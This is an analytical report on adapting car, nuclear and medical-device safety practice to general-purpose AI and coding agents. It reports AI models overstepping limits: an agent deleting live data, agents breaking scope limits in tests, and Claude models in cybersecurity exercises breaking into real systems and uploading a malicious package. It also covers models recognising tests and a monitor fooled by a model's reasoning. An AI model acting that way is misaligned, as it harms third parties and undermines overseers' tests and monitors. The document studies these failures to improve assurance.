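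Good–Turing estimation concerns types of failure that nobody has seen. A developer may also want to know how often a behaviour it has already named will occur once millions of people use the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) proposes a method for this. For each test query, the method estimates the probability that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour, called the elicitation probability. Even a tiny elicitation probability can be measured, because a language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it might produce.

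The highest elicitation probability tends to rise with sample size, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an unusually risky query. The developer measures this trend on a small sample and extrapolates it to a larger one. Suppose the worst of 100 queries triggers the behaviour once in 10 million attempts (10⁻⁷), and the worst of 10,000 does so once in 100,000 (10⁻⁵). The exponent has shrunk from −7 to −5. If it shrinks by the same proportion over the next hundredfold increase, it will reach about −3.6, so the worst of a million queries would trigger the behaviour roughly once in 4,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could work for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

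These forecasts depend on the test queries resembling later use. The paper suggests drawing them from earlier users' queries or from a small trial release, and updating the forecast while the model is in service. This method is promising for estimating the risk in ordinary use before a wide release. It is less useful for estimating the risk from somebody who writes thousands of prompts to produce the behaviour, and it can't forecast a behaviour that the developer didn't think to measure.

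### What 1,072 scenarios cover

Besides recording failures, Jia and colleagues used a language model to help produce test scenarios for agents. Experts wrote seven scenarios for each of 16 types of risk, such as losing sight of the original goal or exceeding permissions. The model generated 100 more for each type, and automated filters kept 60 of those, giving 67 per type and 1,072 in total.

In each test, a second model plays a user who presses the agent to cut corners, and the agent acts through simulated tools. In one scenario, a summary lists every inspection for a building permit as passed, but the underlying records show that the fire inspection has to be repeated. The agent reads those records and, after two more messages urging it to proceed, approves the permit anyway.

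Across 12 models, an average of 47.1% of the test runs were unsafe. Two Claude models stayed below 10%, while Llama 3.3 70B exceeded 80%. The user in these tests pushes for something unsafe in every message, which most users don't do, so the results aren't failure rates for ordinary use. Language models also judged the runs. Human reviewers agreed with the main judging model 78% of the time on a sample of 160 runs, and two reviewers of the same run agreed 80% of the time, so many cases are hard for people to classify too.

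The set covers all 16 of its risk types only because the researchers filled each one with 67 scenarios. As with catalogues of road scenarios, full coverage of a list doesn't show what the list leaves out. In Crane's account, for instance, nobody was pressing the agent to delete anything. A list organised by types of misbehaviour is also unlikely to lead anyone to test Windows folder links.

Jia and colleagues also reran 180 scenarios with up to ten turns instead of four, and the unsafe share rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. For failures that build up over long tasks, it rose from 62.9% to 80%. An agent that works for hours could fail in ways that neither version reveals. The scenarios can already be used to compare models and find weaknesses, but passing them can't establish that an agent is safe for a particular job.

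### Indicators that can overturn a claim

The safety performance indicators that UL 4600 requires for automated cars would also suit coding agents. For example, a company might claim that its agent tries to delete something outside its assigned environment in no more than one in 100,000 sessions. Software between the agent and the cloud provider can block and count these attempts.

If customers run 400,000 sessions in a week, the claim allows about four attempts. Twelve would be strong evidence against it, because at a true rate of one in 100,000, a week with that many would occur less than once in 1,000 weeks. The company would get this evidence without anyone losing data. It should set the threshold and the response before release, because it may be tempted to explain the twelve attempts away if it sees them first.

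Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking lesser claims of this kind for early signs that a critical claim may fail. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, suggest something similar for Google DeepMind's framework. At one level, the framework calls for a safety case showing that incidents will stay below a set number. Because any number above zero seems unacceptable for a catastrophe, they propose counting an incident whenever a safeguard has to act. Several other safeguards would still have to fail before anyone is harmed.

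Data on a general-purpose model is harder to get than data on a fleet of cars. A robotaxi company owns its recordings, while a model developer may not see what happens inside a customer's systems, and privacy rules may prevent the customer from sharing it. Contracts would have to specify which counts the customer reports. Some failures also leave no clear trace. Software can count deletions, but it can't easily count answers that gave somebody dangerous help, because whether an answer did so depends on what the person did next.

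*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking safety claims to live measurements. There seems to be no published trial in which a developer withdrew a safety claim about a general-purpose model because a measurement crossed a threshold fixed in advance. A company could start such a trial now with agents that act through logged tools.

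### Assumptions for each deployer to check

ISO 26262 allows a supplier to develop a part as an "element out of context", before knowing which car will use it. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the rest of the car, and the car maker checks whether those assumptions hold. The developer of a general-purpose model is in a similar position, since it doesn't know who will use the model or for what.

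For coding agents, the developer could publish assumptions that each deployer has to test.

| Developer's assumption | Deployer's check |
|---|---|
| The agent can't reach credentials for live data | Search its environment for tokens and try each one on a dummy live volume |
| A person confirms every deletion | Request a deletion and see whether the system waits |
| Backups survive if the data are deleted | Delete a test volume and restore it |

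The checks have to be tests because a deployer may be wrong about its own system. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, an unsigned repost of what appears to be Crane's account, reports that the company did not know its token could delete live data, so a manager filling in a form would have confirmed the first assumption in good faith.

McDermid and colleagues warn that analysing a component out of context is difficult even for hardware. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A car maker could fit a motor at each wheel, motors at the rear only, or one motor on the rear axle and one at each front wheel. A motor failure has different consequences in each arrangement, and analysing all of them was more complex than analysing one actual car.

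A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so the approach looks feasible for one well-defined use, such as coding agents with access to cloud storage, but not for everything a model might do. To help deployers with other uses, McDermid and colleagues suggest that model developers tell them about general classes of failure, such as distributional shift, in which a model operates in conditions unlike those in its training data. Each deployer would then work out how such a failure could occur in its own setting, for example whether differences between French and German road signs could cause a car to choose an unsafe path. McDermid and colleagues describe this idea as speculative and call for research on it.

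### York's BIG argument

If the developer states the assumptions and the deployer checks them, each holds part of the safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure for joining the parts. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The structure has four linked arguments, shown here with hypothetical claims for a coding agent.

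| Argument | Claim |
|---|---|
| Ethics | The businesses that could lose data also benefit from the agent, and they accept the risk |
| System | The agent can't delete live data, because its credentials don't allow it |
| Model for a specific purpose | The version adapted for coding asks before it deletes anything |
| General-purpose model | The underlying model doesn't conceal its actions or undermine oversight |

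The ethics argument rests on the system argument, which rests on the arguments about models. This division makes sense because only some dangers depend on how a model is used. Whether deletion is harmful depends on what the volume holds, so the deployer has to argue that point. A model that hides its behaviour during tests is a concern in any use, and only its developer can do much about it.

The York researchers illustrate the link between a hazard and a model using the example of a system that learned to recommend drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can harm patients. The system recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for doctors. The system's figure fell to 8% after the researchers penalized such changes during training and gave the model information about the previous dose.

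That is good evidence that starting from a hazard can improve a model trained for one purpose. Nobody has yet shown the same for a general-purpose model, where one change in training can affect thousands of uses. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that research on safety arguments for such models is at an early stage and call for case studies. A deployer can already use BIG to find gaps between its own argument and its supplier's, though the supplier probably hasn't published all the evidence the deployer needs.

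### Safeguards that fail together

AI companies usually use several safeguards to keep a model from causing a disaster. As with a car's sensors, a second safeguard adds little if it tends to miss the same cases as the first.

A common-cause failure occurs when one problem defeats several safeguards. Railway kept PocketOS's backups on the same volume as its data. The backups protected against a failing disk, but one command deleted them along with the data.

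McDermid and colleagues expect the same problem with AI safeguards. Two models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations, even if they come from different companies. A developer may also build its filter by adapting the model the filter is meant to check, so a prompt that misleads one could mislead the other. They think the risk is greatest when the safety argument relies on an AI adviser to judge another AI, especially if the adviser has learned to game its own evaluation.

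The method for checking whether safeguards fail independently needs little adapting for general-purpose AI. Engineers list the safeguards and ask what each pair shares, such as training data, a base model, credentials or a supplier. They then test the second safeguard on the cases that the first one missed. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that no feasible amount of testing can prove that failures are independent, although testing can support modest confidence and reveal signs of dependence. Companies can start now, as long as they don't multiply the safeguards' failure rates and present the result as the overall risk.

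### Simpler guards around the model

Bloomfield and Rushby take this reasoning further. They think learned components cannot currently achieve high assurance, which might mean no more than one harmful failure in a million uses. They would therefore put as little trust as possible in the model and more in simpler components around it, ending with conventional software that engineers can fully check. For example, a learned system can fly a drone while an ordinary navigation system checks that the drone is inside its permitted airspace and takes over if it leaves.

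Nuclear power stations layer three such systems. The control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if conditions drift, and a shutdown system stops the reactor. Only the shutdown system needs the highest assurance. The other two keep expensive emergency shutdowns rare. For a coding agent, a second model could hold back suspicious commands, while a compulsory 48-hour delay would protect the data if both models were wrong.

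Developers also train models to be cautious, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can show such internal guardrails to be independent of the behaviour they restrain. In a case like Antipov's, a model that mistakes a live system for a test environment will also treat deletion as harmless, so its caution doesn't help. The delay still works because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby worry that, as models improve, companies will trust them more and remove such outside checks.

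This approach depends on whether a simple guard can recognise the danger. A command to delete a volume looks the same whatever the reason for it, so ordinary software can stop it. A request to rewrite an essay might come from a language learner or a plagiarist, and the text alone may not show which. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that general rules built into a guard can't provide assurance in such cases. The approach therefore suits agents that act through a limited set of commands much better than chatbots whose answers are the risk.

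They also ask model developers to provide "hooks" where a deployer can attach its own checks. Companies can already build many such guards, but a crude guard sometimes blocks legitimate work, and a developer who has to wait 48 hours to free up disk space may look for a way around the guard.

### Prompt lists and a case for the other side

UL 4600's prompts are questions for later teams, based on earlier failures. After the PocketOS accident, a list for coding agents could include whether the agent can find credentials that nobody gave it for the task, and whether deleting data also deletes the backups.

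Such a prompt list would need frequent updates, because three different triggers for the same kind of loss appeared in 2026. Incident databases and the 16 risk types from Jia and colleagues could supply the first version, which would take weeks rather than years to write. There is little evidence that prompt lists prevent accidents in any industry, but asking the questions takes little effort.

Somebody independent should then check the answers. McDermid and colleagues note that in older industries, the level of independence generally rises with the potential for harm. They think there might be considerable merit in a proposal under which the developer presents a safety case, a red team presents a "risk case" against it, and a regulator sees both. This could counter confirmation bias better than an ordinary review, because the red team's job would be to argue that the system is dangerous.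 However, they report no trial of the idea on frontier AI.

Outside evaluation already happens. Habli and colleagues describe how British and American government institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The tests covered biology, cybersecurity, software development and safeguards, and the American testers found that they could use jailbreaks to get harmful help from the model. METR has since reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in more depth. These evaluations show that outsiders can find important weaknesses, but neither METR nor the institutes can block a release.

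### Approving updates before they exist

A developer of general-purpose AI could agree with an assessor on which updates it may release without a new review, as the maker of a medical device does with a predetermined change control plan. The plan might allow a faster version of a coding model if it completes 3,000 representative tests without an unauthorised deletion. That result would show with 95% confidence that the rate of unauthorised deletions is below one in 1,000 under conditions like those tested. The plan might exclude any update that gives the model new tools.

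The tests would have to be broad because, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, training for one purpose can weaken protections elsewhere. Newer versions aren't uniformly safer. In tests by Jia and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash did much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, while DeepSeek's newer model improved but stayed in the middle of the range.

Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may update a language model without the deployer's control or even knowledge, so the version in use may no longer be the one the deployer assessed. Hospitals usually don't have this problem. A workable plan would require suppliers to announce each update and keep the old version available while deployers repeat their own tests. Lee and colleagues' library of safety-case patterns includes one for updates and redeployment, but that isn't evidence that bounds agreed in advance would catch a harmful update. For now, the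 practice looks usable for a model with one defined job. Before applying it to the underlying general-purpose model, somebody would have to decide which of its many uses the tests should represent.

### The practices compared

| Practice | Change needed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger-and-insufficiency records | Define hazardous behaviour for each use; vary the trigger to test the explanation | Moderate: 170 simulated failures analysed, but no measured effect on safety |
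| STPA | Include the people and companies around the model; reduce the labour | Moderate: useful in other software and narrow AI, one partial demonstration on a frontier agent |
| Rate of new failure types | Bring in new testers and methods before stopping | Weak: sound statistics, no published trial in red-teaming |
| Forecasts of rare behaviours | Use queries that resemble real use | Moderate for ordinary users, weak for determined attackers |
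| Generated scenarios for agents | Add long tasks and technical triggers | Moderate for comparing models, weak for showing that one is safe |
| SPIs fixed in advance | Have deployers report agreed counts | Weak: established for automated cars, no published trial on general-purpose AI |
| Element out of context | Limit it to one kind of use; test every assumption | Weak: difficult even for a car's motor |
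| BIG argument | Get evidence from the model's developer | Weak: worked examples for narrow AI only |
| Common-cause analysis | Look for shared data and base models | Strong in older industries, little direct evidence for AI safeguards |
| Simpler guards around the model | Choose actions that ordinary software can check | Strong for conventional systems, weak where the danger lies in the text |
| Prompt lists | Update them after each new kind of incident | Weak: plausible and cheap, effect unmeasured |
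| Independent assessment | Give assessors access and the power to refuse | Moderate: outside reviews have found real weaknesses |
| Pre-approved model changes | Define the use; give deployers notice and time to test | Weak: in use for medical devices, untested for general-purpose AI |

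## Where do the standards' assumptions fail for general-purpose AI?

Most of these practices are easier to apply to a model with one defined job. They come from industries where the maker knows roughly where its product will operate, users rarely want the product to hurt anyone, and the machine can usually stop when something goes wrong. These and several other assumptions fail for general-purpose AI, some only because companies deploy models so broadly and others because of the model itself.

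### An operational design domain for AI

A robotaxi company can limit its cars to one city, and ordinary software can keep them there by checking a map. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) explains that the car's operational design domain (ODD) determines which essential scenarios the tests must cover. A general-purpose model has no such boundary, because its customers decide what to use it for.

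*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed using ODDs for AI systems in general. The proposal follows aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than a "generic" vehicle. A company would likewise do a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model. The assessment describes each hazard under five headings, shown here with Khlaaf's example of a classifier that looks for skin cancer in pictures.

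| Heading | What it records | Skin cancer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use | Human health |
| Users and agents | The people who use, build or are affected by the system | End user |
| Vector | The part of the system that the hazard comes through | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that may suffer more of the harm | Race |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose | Data |

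The hazard is that the training pictures don't represent some groups properly, so the classifier may miss cancers on non-white skin. The headings work well here, since they prompt the team to ask who is missing from the data.

Khlaaf's categories work less well as a way to search for every hazard. Khlaaf asks assessors to go through all the subcategories and consider how the subcategories interact. The baseline list has eight kinds of users and agents, six vectors, 19 protected characteristics and seven assets, which makes 6,384 combinations for each of the 17 applications it names. A team would have to use its judgement to skip most combinations. Khlaaf also leaves the likelihood of harm out of scope, so the method can rank hazards only if somebody else supplies the probabilities.

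Specifying a model's domain also doesn't keep the model within it. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 open-weight models a specific job and instructions to refuse everything else. On average, the models failed to refuse 12% of plainly off-topic questions and 71% of similar questions disguised to look relevant. Prompts that pointed a model back to its instructions helped considerably. The questions were harmless and the models are now old, so the figures are better evidence that the weakness exists than of how large it is today.

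*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, puts agents under more pressure. It gave eight models security-testing jobs with stated limits and placed the goal outside those limits. The agents broke the limits in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. The paper treats these rates as an upper bound because real jobs usually offer a permitted way to succeed. More capable models didn't necessarily break the limits more often. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher on ability than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and stayed within the limits far more often.

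*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, argues that every AI application would benefit from an ODD, and mentions a model that looks for defects in pictures of welds. The argument is convincing for the welding model because the factory controls which pictures reach it. A company can get part of the same benefit from a general-purpose model if ordinary software limits the model's data and tools, since instructions alone are too weak a boundary.

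### Users who mean harm

ISO 21448 leaves deliberate abuse out of scope. This gap is tolerable for cars, because few drivers want to crash and a driver who tampers with one car endangers only the people near it. Misuse of a general-purpose model can cause much wider harm. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including influence operations, fraud and biological misuse. These are only the cases Anthropic found, so they don't show how common misuse is.

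Attackers also make the failure rate in ordinary traffic a very poor measure of harm. Suppose a safeguard fails for one request in ten million. If ordinary users send a million requests a day, one of them will hit the gap about every ten days, probably without wanting anything dangerous. An attacker can search for the gap, use it repeatedly and tell others about it. The jump from 12% to 71% in the off-topic tests shows how much a disguise can change a failure rate.

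Security engineers have long dealt with opponents who search for weaknesses, so one reply is to use their methods as well. Khlaaf distinguishes between safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, and security, which protects the system from hostile surroundings. Misuse of a model involves both, since the attacker first gets past the model's defences and then uses its abilities to harm other people. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios.

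A stronger reply is to build a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. Ziosi and colleagues compare this with inherently safe design, which safety engineers prefer to guards and warnings because guards can fail and people ignore warnings. They cite early evidence that leaving material out of the training data can work for complex scientific knowledge, though not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Removing knowledge after training is less reliable, because determined users can often recover it.

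### Tests that a model can recognise

Testing a car's brakes on a wet track assumes that they will respond in much the same way on a wet road, and they do. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) identifies a similar "silent assumption" behind safety tests of language models, that behaviour in a test is a reliable guide to behaviour in use.

That assumption is doubtful because current models can often tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 transcripts of both and asked 12 models to sort them. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three closed-model families, the newest model did best. Because the researchers asked the models directly, they treat the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted.

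It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. In one study it cites, models that mentioned being tested behaved much as usual. In another, reasoning about being tested made models take fewer covert actions. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. In hazardous episodes, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely 24% of the time when it suspected a test and 39% of the time when it did not. The two sets of episodes may have differed in other ways, and overall the experiment found no systematic effect on outcomes.

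If the difference were causal, and the model recognised every test but never suspected one in use, testers would measure 24% for a model whose real rate was 39%. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

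Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from recordings of real work, and they can publish a score for how recognisable each test is. Access to a model's internals sometimes lets them go further. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved as it did with real users. The researchers had planted that behaviour themselves, and it is harder to find one that nobody planted.

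### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

A model can also make the opposite mistake. In the four break-ins during cybersecurity tests, an accidental internet connection put Claude models outside the conditions everyone had assumed. Anthropic's September 2026 analysis found that the models had plenty of evidence of this.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and fifteen systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed the same pieces of evidence, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. In reruns with stronger hints, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

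Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. An internal research model first decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. Anthropic thinks the model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

Anthropic suspects that training contributed. Many training environments are simulations, so a model may lean towards concluding that it is in one whenever it is unsure. Aviation guidance requires a system to detect when it has left its operational design domain (ODD), but here the model judging the conditions was also pursuing a task that depended on that judgment.

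Anthropic believes that isolating the exercise from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. Its new blocking monitors also catch this behaviour reliably. Both measures work regardless of how the model interprets its surroundings, but neither corrects the biased reasoning.

### When stopping isn't possible

A robotaxi that leaves its operational design domain (ODD) can usually slow down and stop, though the Cruise crash showed that even a fallback needs its own hazard analysis. A chatbot can refuse to answer. Stopping safely is harder for an agent, because halting halfway through moving a company's records might leave two incomplete copies.

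In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task when it found that its target was no longer accessible, then tried seven more times. It had no way to end the task, and it went on to break into other organisations' systems. This failure looks easy to repair. Developers can give every agent a working way to stop and can design long tasks so that each intermediate state is safe.

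An agent that has a way to stop must also be inclined to use it. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. The other's training left out these exercises and also penalised unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, safety tests at the time showed only a small difference, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. Car makers face similar pressure, since passengers dislike a car that keeps stopping.

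Another fallback is to stop the whole service. A company can do this when the model runs on its own computers, although customers who depend on the service lose it at once. The company can't recall weights that other people have downloaded.

### One model, millions of copies

Suppose 10,000 companies each employ an accountant, and each accountant has a 1% chance of overlooking a new kind of fraud. If the accountants work independently, about 100 companies will miss it, and almost certainly not all of them. If every company instead uses the same model, and there is a 1% chance that the model can't recognise the fraud, the average is still 100 companies, but there is a 99% chance that none miss it and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do.

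Cars in a fleet also share software, as in the Waymo case involving a towed pickup. But each car has to meet the triggering condition on its own road, and the company can ground the fleet after the first few crashes. An attacker who discovers a trigger for a language model can send it to thousands of deployments within hours.

Lee and colleagues caution that statistical safety arguments are sensitive to assumptions of independence, and the same concern applies to a model and its monitor. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, built on Claude Opus 4.8, on the incident transcripts. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning about a simulation misled it too. It flagged about 50% when that reasoning was removed. But removing reasoning can also make a monitor less effective. In the research model's case, the monitor would probably have missed the attack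 if the model hadn't written that it had caused harm.

Companies can reduce shared failures by using models trained on different data, releasing updates in stages, and running one monitor that reads a model's reasoning and another that sees only its actions. These steps help most with ordinary errors.

### New versions and old evidence

The safety evidence for a car is useful only if the car stays the same for long enough, and frequent software updates already make that assumption less reliable. Versions of a general-purpose model can differ a great deal. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action.

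| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

These rates come from an automated tester trying to provoke bad behaviour, so they aren't rates for ordinary use. But a developer who relied on the Opus 4.7 results to predict how Mythos 5 would behave would have been badly wrong.

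High request volume gives general-purpose AI one advantage here. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens in no more than one request in a million, a developer needs about three million requests without that failure. A service that handles ten billion requests a day receives that many in 26 seconds. For failures that software can detect, a new version could therefore build up its own record quickly, though at its users' risk. The problem remains for failures that hardly ever happen, develop over months, or need an expert to recognise them.

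### A catastrophe that must not happen once

Older industries set numerical limits even on the risk of disaster. According to Ziosi and colleagues, failures that prevent an American airliner from flying and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, while a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

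If society applied the looser nuclear limit to AI, it would tolerate a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe per year. By the test-length formula used for cars, it would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that AI met this limit. A car company can shorten such a test by running thousands of cars at once, but running more copies of a model doesn't help because the limit applies to all the copies together, so each copy has to be safer as their number grows. Ten years of worldwide use without a catastrophe would, with the same confidence, rule out only an annual chance above about 26%.

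A failure during the test would also be unacceptable. Engineers can repair the fault and start again after a test car crashes, but a catastrophe on the scale considered here may leave nobody able to do that. Even a smaller one would be the harm that the test was meant to prevent.

Counting near misses doesn't solve this, because the risk also depends on what share of them would grow into a catastrophe. If AI systems cause 100 serious near misses a year and that share is one in 100,000, the annual risk is about one in 1,000. If the share is one in 1,000, the annual risk is nearly 10%. For cars, engineers can estimate such shares from crash records. Ziosi and colleagues note that loss of control has no relevant historical data, and that how to use expert judgement properly instead is still underexplored.

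Better statistics can narrow a different gap, the uncertainty about kinds of failure nobody has seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) extends Good–Turing estimation to give an upper limit on the chance that the next output contains such a failure. A developer can check this limit after every test and stop whenever it is low enough. Repeated checking would invalidate an ordinary confidence limit, because sooner or later chance produces a good-looking result. On recorded sessions of coding agents, the method gave tighter limits than the simpler methods it was compared with.

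The basic guarantee assumes that test tasks come independently from the same fixed mixture as later use, though an extension allows the mixture to differ. It also puts an upper limit on how often failures of a kind not seen in testing occur, but not on how bad they are. If the limit is one in 10,000 and the service handles ten billion requests a day, up to a million responses on the first day could contain such a failure. Nearly all of these failures might be trivial, but the method can't show that they all are.

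### Arguments that don't count accidents

Flight tests alone can't establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours either, but aircraft engineers can start from the measured failure rates of hardware parts. Khlaaf points out that this doesn't work for learned components, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

The argument from inability does not require an accident rate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches it for a model that many people use in open-ended ways. If the model falls far short of the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe, the argument holds for both careless and malicious users. METR's agreement that Anthropic's models posed a low risk in July 2026 rested mainly on limited capability, so the case for safety depends heavily on this kind of argument for now.

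Another option is to argue that a barrier prevents the harm. A model can't shut down a power station if it has no connection to the station's controls, and engineers can inspect the wiring without understanding the model. This argument works for harms that require access to particular equipment, but not for dangerous advice, because a person can carry the advice past any barrier.

Such arguments can also be wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines the inability argument for cyberattacks and argues that some doubt will probably remain even in a well-supported case. That doubt can account for most of the estimated risk. Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious error, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the argument's figure. For the worst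 outcomes, finding errors in the argument matters more than refining its numbers, which is a strong reason to pay independent critics to look for them.

### What a narrower deployment would repair

Suppose a railway uses a general-purpose model to answer passengers' questions. The model can read the timetable and do nothing else.

| Assumption | For the timetable assistant | What remains in the model |
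|---|---|---|
| Bounded domain | Holds for data and tools, which ordinary software controls | It may still answer off-topic questions |
| Well-meaning users | Matters less, since an attacker gains no access to anything valuable | Any dangerous knowledge |
| Tests that represent use | Mostly holds, because staff can test it on recorded questions | The ability to recognise other tests |
| Tolerable, measurable accident rate | Holds, because wrong answers are common enough to count and rarely serious | Abilities that could cause a catastrophe elsewhere |
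| Safe fallback | Holds, because it can send passengers to the ticket office | A tendency to push on with longer tasks |
| Independent failures | Matters less, because an error affects one railway | The same weakness in every other copy |
| Slow updates | Holds if the railway can keep one version until the next has passed its tests | Unpredictable differences between versions |

The assistant in the middle column poses something close to an ordinary industrial safety problem, and the railway could use most of the car industry's methods on it. But restricting the assistant this way gives up much of what makes the model useful, so competitors will be tempted to offer assistants that can also buy tickets, change hotel bookings and read passengers' email.

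The railway can do little about the last column. The railway's restrictions don't apply to the model's other customers, and a single deployment without them could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The developer has to make that part of the safety argument before anyone else gets the model.
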